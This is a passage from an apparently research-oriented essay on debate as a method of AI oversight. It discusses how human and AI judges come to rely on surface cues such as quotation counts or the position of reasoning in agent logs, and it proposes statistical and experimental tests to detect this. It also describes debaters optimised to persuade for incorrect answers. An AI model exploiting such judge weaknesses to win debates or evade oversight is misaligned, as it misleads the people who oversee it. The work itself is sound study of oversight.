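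For debates, a researcher would record how the two sides differ on each feature, train the program on some of the debates, and test it on debates about other stories. Testing it on questions by the same writers shows what a judge could have learned during the study, while using questions by new writers shows how well the cue would generalize.

Researchers now use similar checks on benchmarks for AI judges. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks in which a model must find the step that caused a failure in an AI agent's step-by-step log. In one set, the benchmark's designers had inserted an error into each of the 311 logs, and in 310 of them the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, ignoring its content, is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

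*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that some labels in agent logs follow a convention. In the τ-bench benchmark, replaying the log could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. Where verified steps are rare, the label almost always marks where the agent gave up, so a program can find it by choosing the last step. In failures with a verified step, position predicts the decisive step hardly better than chance. QuALITY has a milder form of this problem, because some answers marked correct reflect what the question writer intended more than what the story says.

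A high score from a cue alone proves that the cue exists, but judges may never have used it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses this distinction for language models. In Xu and Gao's experiment, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 could have scored almost 100% by looking for where the reasoning ended, but they scored between 56% and 59%. When the researchers added a stock sentence to every step after that point, so that the reasoning ran to the end of the log, only one of the models' 536 correct answers moved to the new end point.

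A low score from a program given only part of each example can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, hid the answers in a version of SNLI by adding one code word to the description and another to the sentence. Neither word predicted the answer alone, but together they always identified it, so a program given only one part could do no better than chance. In the unaltered SNLI, a program given only the sentence was 70.1% accurate, and adding a single noun from the description raised its accuracy to 74.6%.

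Debates could contain similar combinations. Suppose the correct side quotes more when the question asks what happened, and the incorrect side quotes more when it asks why. A program that only counts quotations would miss this pattern, but an attentive judge could learn both rules.

### Accuracy where a cue points the wrong way

Researchers can test whether judges use a cue by comparing their accuracy in debates where it points to the correct side with their accuracy in debates where it points to the incorrect side. Suppose a judge decides 60% of debates from the evidence, always correctly, and follows the cue in the rest. She will be right every time the cue points to the correct side, but only 60% of the time when it points to the incorrect side.

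| Debates | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cue points to the correct side | 100% |
| Cue points to the incorrect side | 60% |
| All debates, cue validity 0.75 | 90% |
| All debates, each direction equally common | 80% |

The 40-point gap equals the share of cases in which she follows the cue, regardless of how often the cue is right. A judge who reached 90% without using the cue would score about 90% in both groups.

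Comparing judges' accuracy when a cue points the right way with their accuracy when it points the wrong way can mislead if the second set of debates is harder for other reasons. When the correct side quotes less than its opponent, the story may contain little direct support for the right answer, and a judge who never counts quotations will also do worse. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI by whether their surface program had sorted the sentences correctly. One of the best models of the time scored 92.6% on the sentences the program got right and 71.3% on the others. They concluded that such models relied heavily on artifacts, but some of the gap may exist because the second group was harder in general. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the cue within a debate, as Khan and colleagues did for a model judge when they changed the marks on verified quotations.

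The absence of a gap can also be informative. On a second benchmark, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a program using surface features each located 82 of 163 errors. GPT-4.1 found 57% of the errors the program missed, slightly more than its overall rate of 50%. If the model had relied on the same features, it should have done worse on those errors.

Debate studies may not have enough verdicts for this comparison. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time when the cue points to the correct side and 80% when it does not. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs in each group about

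(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.80)² ≈ 72

independent judgments. Groups of equal size would be unusual, though. With a validity of 0.75, the cue points the wrong way in only one debate out of four, and the researcher needs about 61 of those and 184 of the others, or 245 in all. The New York study had 154 human debates.

Verdicts also cluster, since some judges are better than others and some questions are easier. If each judge gives six verdicts in each group and those verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, correcting for clustering raises the number of verdicts needed for the no-argument baseline from 72 to 108. With 20 verdicts per question and a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to about 480. Clustering by judge matters less when each judge contributes to both groups, because differences in general skill then largely cancel out. Michael and colleagues found no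 clear evidence that the choice of question strongly determined a debate's outcome, but they averaged fewer than two debates per question, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Researchers can roughly check for cues in the wording of the answers by pooling judges' verdicts. If all the judges follow the same misleading cue on a question, their majority vote will often be wrong. In the example above, if different judges can settle different cases from the evidence, a majority vote of five would be right on only about 92% of questions. If each judge were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the vote would be right 99% of the time.

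Khan and colleagues combined up to six debate verdicts per question, giving confident ones more weight, and accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This suggests judges were not all following one strong wording cue. The evidence is weak because on 47 questions the difference between 92% and 98% is about three questions, and weighting by confidence may have contributed to the gain. The result also tells us little about cues in the arguments, since each judge saw a different transcript.

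### A regression on cue, evidence and experience

Neither check shows whether reliance on a cue grows with practice. For that, researchers can model each judge's choice between side A and side B:

log-odds(judge chooses A) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*E* + *β*₃(*C* × *N*) + *β*₄(*E* × *N*)

- *C* is 1 if the cue points to A, −1 if it points to B and 0 if the sides are level.
- *E* is how much better A's evidence is than B's, according to readers who know the story.
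- *N* is the judge's experience, measured here in tens of completed sessions.

If judges learn to rely on the cue, *β*₃ is positive. If they learn to weigh evidence better, *β*₄ is positive, and both can happen at once. Suppose *β*₀ is 0, *β*₁ is 0.2 and *β*₃ is 0.3, and the evidence is evenly balanced. A new judge then has a 55% chance of choosing the side that the cue favours, and after 20 sessions her chance is 69%.

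The weights on *C* and *E* should vary from judge to judge, since people differ in what they attend to. Researchers should also allow for one answer to a question simply sounding better than the other. Michael and colleagues' mixed-effects model is a reasonable starting point, but it includes no cues, evidence ratings or measure of practice.

The hardest part is measuring the evidence. If the ratings are crude, researchers may attribute to quotation an effect that came from evidence the ratings missed, and a judge who weighed the evidence carefully will seem to have been counting quotations. On the New York feedback forms, debaters rated how good the story's evidence was for each side and how effectively each side had used it. But they filled out the forms after seeing the verdict and the correct answer, so hindsight may have raised their ratings of the winner's evidence, which would hide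 part of a cue's effect. Readers who know the story but not the verdict would give more useful ratings.

The effect of experience is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes during a study, such as changes in the debaters or the instructions. Separating them requires varying the order of sessions between judges, so that some judge a given debate early and others late. The New York data include only about eight human debates per judge, so an analysis could detect only a very large change. Khan and colleagues have far more verdicts and randomized the order of questions within each experiment, so their records are a better place to start.

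### What judges' explanations can reveal

A regression can test only the cues that someone thought to measure. Judges' written explanations, which both founding studies collected, may reveal others. A researcher could sort the explanations by the reason given, without knowing which verdicts were correct, and check whether reasons such as "he dodged my question" become more common as judges gain practice.

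However, people don't always know what influenced them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, changes in style affected verdicts, but only 8% to 21% of participants could identify the change in the debate they had read. A judge may also give a respectable reason instead of the real one. Khan and colleagues selected judges partly for the quality of their explanations, which favours people who write good reasons, whether or not those reasons decided their verdicts.

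As a partial check, the debaters and the judge both reported on the New York forms how sound the judge's reasoning had been and whether the judge had decided for the right reasons. Debaters know the story, so they can recognise when a judge has justified a good verdict badly. But they can't see an influence that the judge never mentioned, and the winner has little reason to criticise the judge's reasoning. Researchers can therefore best use judges' explanations to find possible cues, then test those cues by changing them.

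### Balancing and reversing cues

If a cue points to the correct side as often as to the incorrect side, judges gain nothing by learning it. The simplest way to create this balance is to discard debates. Suppose a cue separates the sides in 300 debates and points to the correct side in 225 of them, a validity of 0.75. A researcher would keep all 75 debates where it points to the incorrect side and 75 of the other 225, losing half of the debates.

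Balancing several cues at once quickly becomes impractical. Five cues that can each point either way have 32 combinations, so the 200 usable questions that Khan and colleagues had for human judges would give only about six per combination. Removing the cases in which a cue works can also create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if all false sentences containing "no" were removed from SNLI, "no" would become a sign that a sentence was not false. They recommend balancing such words across the sentence types instead of removing them.

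Researchers could rewrite questions instead of removing them, but rewriting can introduce new flaws. Balepur and colleagues give the example of MMLU-Pro, a revision of a well-known multiple-choice test. A language model wrote additional wrong answers to make the questions harder, but some of the new options were implausible, and some questions ended up with more than one correct answer.

Reversing a cue, so that it usually points to the incorrect side, exposes reliance on it much more clearly. But if judges receive feedback on such debates, they may learn to distrust the side with more quotations even when those quotations prove its case. Suppose the judge in the example practises on debates where the cue has a validity of 0.25. She learns to vote against it in the cases that the evidence doesn't settle. On ordinary debates, where its validity is 0.75, her accuracy is then

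0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70

or 10 points lower than if she had guessed in those cases. It is therefore better to balance cues during practice and to reverse them only in a final test without feedback.

### Easy training, hard testing and no feedback

Khan and colleagues used the most developed safeguards in the debate studies. They gave judges feedback only on the easy magazine questions used for training, because they wanted the human study to resemble real oversight, where people have correct answers for easy problems but not for hard ones.

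The team selected judges without using the correct answers, just as it had kept those answers out of the judges' practice on fiction. In the screening week, each of the 30 recruits answered 24 hard fiction questions without feedback. The team removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose explanations it rated as poor. It looked at accuracy only afterwards, and found that accuracy ranked the recruits in much the same order as agreement had.

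Feedback can teach judges something false even when the scoring rule is sound. During training, judges saw a score that rewarded accurate statements of confidence, but many concluded that the best strategy was to be as confident as possible every time. The team removed the score and gave the judges a separate exercise in stating confidence.

These precautions work best against cues in the subject matter. A judge who learns how magazine questions sound won't necessarily know which plot twist a science-fiction question is about. Some habits may even lower her accuracy, such as choosing the obvious answer, which is usually right on easy questions but often wrong on hard ones.

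Cues in the form of a debate could carry over from training to the experiments much more easily, because both used the same protocols and quotation checks. If the incorrect side more often had yellow, unverified quotations in debates about magazine articles, a judge could learn to watch for yellow text and apply that rule to debates about fiction. Lies about easy questions may also be clumsier, so training could make such cues look more reliable than they are. With 12 training debates per person, judges could have learned only the strongest cues this way.

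Selecting judges by agreement also has a weakness, because it can favor judges who rely on a cue. Suppose the evidence settles 60% of the screening debates for everyone, and most recruits decide the rest by the same cue. A recruit who follows the cue always agrees with the majority, while one who guesses on the unsettled debates agrees 80% of the time overall and may be rejected. On similar debates where the cue is worthless, both would be right 80% of the time. If the cue is valid on the screening questions, accuracy there can't reveal the problem, because following the cue raises both accuracy and agreement.

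Withholding feedback also slows real learning. In a third of the human debates that New York judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded them. A judge who never sees the correct answers may not discover that this is a mistake. Some of these mistakes can be prevented without feedback, though, for example by making judges wait for another round in such cases, as Michael and colleagues suggest.

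For future systems, Michael and colleagues recommend giving skilled judges continuous feedback and training an AI judge on their verdicts. If the human judges have learned an artifact, the AI judge may learn it from them. A reasonable compromise is to give feedback during practice on cue-balanced debates, and to show judges the passage that settles the question along with the answer. This may work better than showing the answer alone, since Karelaia and Hogarth found that information about the task helps people more than outcomes do.

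### New question writers and better liars

Replacing the question writers removes their personal habits, but new writers may pick up the same patterns from the instructions. The guidelines for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, gave writers one example, about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence in the example mentioned "animals outdoors", and the possibly true sentence said the dogs were running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues found these patterns throughout the dataset, with general words like "animal" in true sentences and statements of purpose in possibly true ones. Researchers who hire new writers for a debate experiment should therefore also change the examples and incentives.

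Using several language models to write questions may add less variety than expected. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) took programs that rely on surface cues and trained them on sentences that language models had written in the style of SNLI. The programs did much better on sentences by other language models than on the human-written ones, which suggests that different models' writing contains similar cues. A judge who had learned the cues in one model's questions might do well on another's without having learned anything more general.

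New debaters can remove cues that come from one debater's weaknesses. Researchers can also make the existing debaters harder to read by optimising them to win from either side. Khan and colleagues scored debaters by how often they won when each argued once for each answer, so a debater who could defend only the truth would not score highest. The model that stood in for the judge selected whichever of the sixteen versions of an argument it rated most persuasive, without access to the story, for correct and incorrect answers alike. If confident phrasing or heavy quotation wins votes, debaters for the incorrect answer will come to use it too, and it will become a less reliable sign of the correct answer.

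This pressure works only on features that the selecting model responds to. It might not remove a stray word such as "critique". People and models also differ in what persuades them. Human judges found two weaker sets of debaters about equally persuasive, although model judges had rated one far above the other.

Researchers could go further by training a program on the surface cues and rejecting arguments whose side it can identify, though people may still find cues that the program misses. A similar problem arose with SWAG, a test of everyday common sense. Its designers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of programs relying on surface cues, but as Feng and colleagues note, a stronger model then solved the test easily.

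### Adjusting for length and style

When researchers can't change the material, they can try to remove a cue's influence statistically. This is established practice in rankings of chatbots by human preference. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In 2024 its operators introduced a ranking that adjusts for style, and in 2025 they made it the default. The model behind it has the form

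log-odds(A beats B) = *θ*(A) − *θ*(B) + *γ* × (difference in style)

where *θ* is a model's strength and *γ* measures how much voters favour a feature. The features include the length of the answers and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The adjusted ranking uses only *θ*, so it estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style.

Debate researchers could similarly take the regression on cue and evidence, set *C* to zero, and predict how often judges would still choose the correct side. For the judge in the example, the estimate should be close to 80%, the accuracy she would have on a balanced set.

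The main objection to adjustment is that it can remove real differences in quality. Suppose judges care only about an argument's quality, which correlates 0.6 with length because better arguments contain more evidence. A regression that includes length but has no measure of quality will give length a large weight, even though no judge cared about length. Removing everything that length predicts also removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in quality. The problem may be worse in debate than in chatbot rankings, because the correct side may write or quote more when the story supports it.

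Adjusted accuracy is useful as a second estimate, but it shouldn't replace the raw figure. Rewriting the arguments separates style from substance more cleanly, but researchers have to check that it worked. Xu and Gao had a model reword the step that contained the error in each log. People who reviewed 60 of the rewrites judged 56 equivalent to the originals and four slightly different. The surface program still found the error in 273 of 285 reworded logs, so the rewriting had kept most of the cue along with the meaning.

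### A crossed transfer test

The most direct test of artifact learning would compare practised and new judges on familiar and changed debates. The changed debates would have new question writers and debaters, and the suspected cue would be balanced or reversed. Researchers would screen one pool of recruits, then choose half at random to practise with feedback. Random choice matters because experienced judges have often passed a selection process that new judges have not. Everyone would then judge both types of debate in random order, without feedback.

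The table shows the results we would expect from judges like the one in the earlier example. New judges settle 60% of cases from the evidence and guess in the rest. Practice either teaches them a cue with a validity of 0.75 or raises the share they settle from evidence to 80%.

| Judges | Familiar debates | Changed debates, cue balanced | Changed debates, cue reversed (validity 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
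| New | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Practised, learned the cue | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Practised, learned to use evidence | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Scores on familiar debates alone can't show whether practised judges have learned general judging skill or the quirks of the dataset or protocol. If they have learned quirks, their lead over new judges would shrink or reverse on debates where those cues have been changed. If both groups' scores drop by the same number of points, the changed debates are probably just harder. If practised judges keep only part of their lead, they have probably learned both some general skill and some quirks.

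The test needs far fewer judgments if the cue is reversed rather than balanced. Balancing the cue reduces the practised judges' lead by 10 points, and detecting this with 80% power takes about 450 independent judgments in each of the four combinations of judge and debate. Reversing it changes the lead by 20 points, which takes only about 120 to detect. Clustering would increase both numbers, but Khan and colleagues collected more than 6,000 judgments, so a project of that size could run either version.

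Practised judges might also lose their lead because an unfamiliar format distracts them. To check for this, researchers could include debates that look different but keep the cue. The lead should persist in these debates if it came from the cue. Researchers could also have a third group practise for just as long on cue-balanced debates. If that group does better than the others on changed debates, the design of the practice matters more than the amount.

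Xu and Gao ran essentially this test with AI judges, some with no training on the benchmark and others trained on its correct answers. All of the models judged the original logs, then versions in which extra reasoning after the error moved the cue to the end of the log.

| AI judge | Accuracy on original logs | Loss when the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 58.8% | 4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untrained | 57.2% | 9.0 points |
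| Qwen3-8B, trained | 99.7–100% | 31–36 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 99.7–100% | 98–99 points |

The smaller trained model went from near perfection to almost total failure although the errors had not changed, which is the pattern of artifact learning. The added text can't explain most of the loss, because it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points before training. As a control, Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to every step before the error, which left the cue in place, and the trained models they tested did no worse.

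The larger trained model still scored between 64% and 69% after the change, better than GPT-4.1. It may have learned something about real errors, or it may have used a second cue in the wording. A program that read each step separately still found about 91% of the errors, so good performance on the altered logs doesn't prove that a judge compared the steps.

The trained models also failed in an unexpected way. At most 8.4% of the answers that had matched the old cue moved to the new end of the reasoning, and most of the mistakes were scattered over other late steps. A researcher who had checked only whether answers followed the cue would have concluded that the models hardly used it. Similarly, a human judge who has learned to look for thin quotation may become confused when both sides quote heavily, without switching to the side that quotes more. Researchers therefore have to measure the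 loss of accuracy as well as the direction of the mistakes.

The result shows that the design can separate learned artifacts from skill, but it is weak evidence of how strongly people would be affected. Each trained model learned from about 250 logs with their correct answers, while the average New York participant saw about 43 sessions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people had trouble after an update to a program they had learned to work with, which suggests that people can show the same kind of loss.
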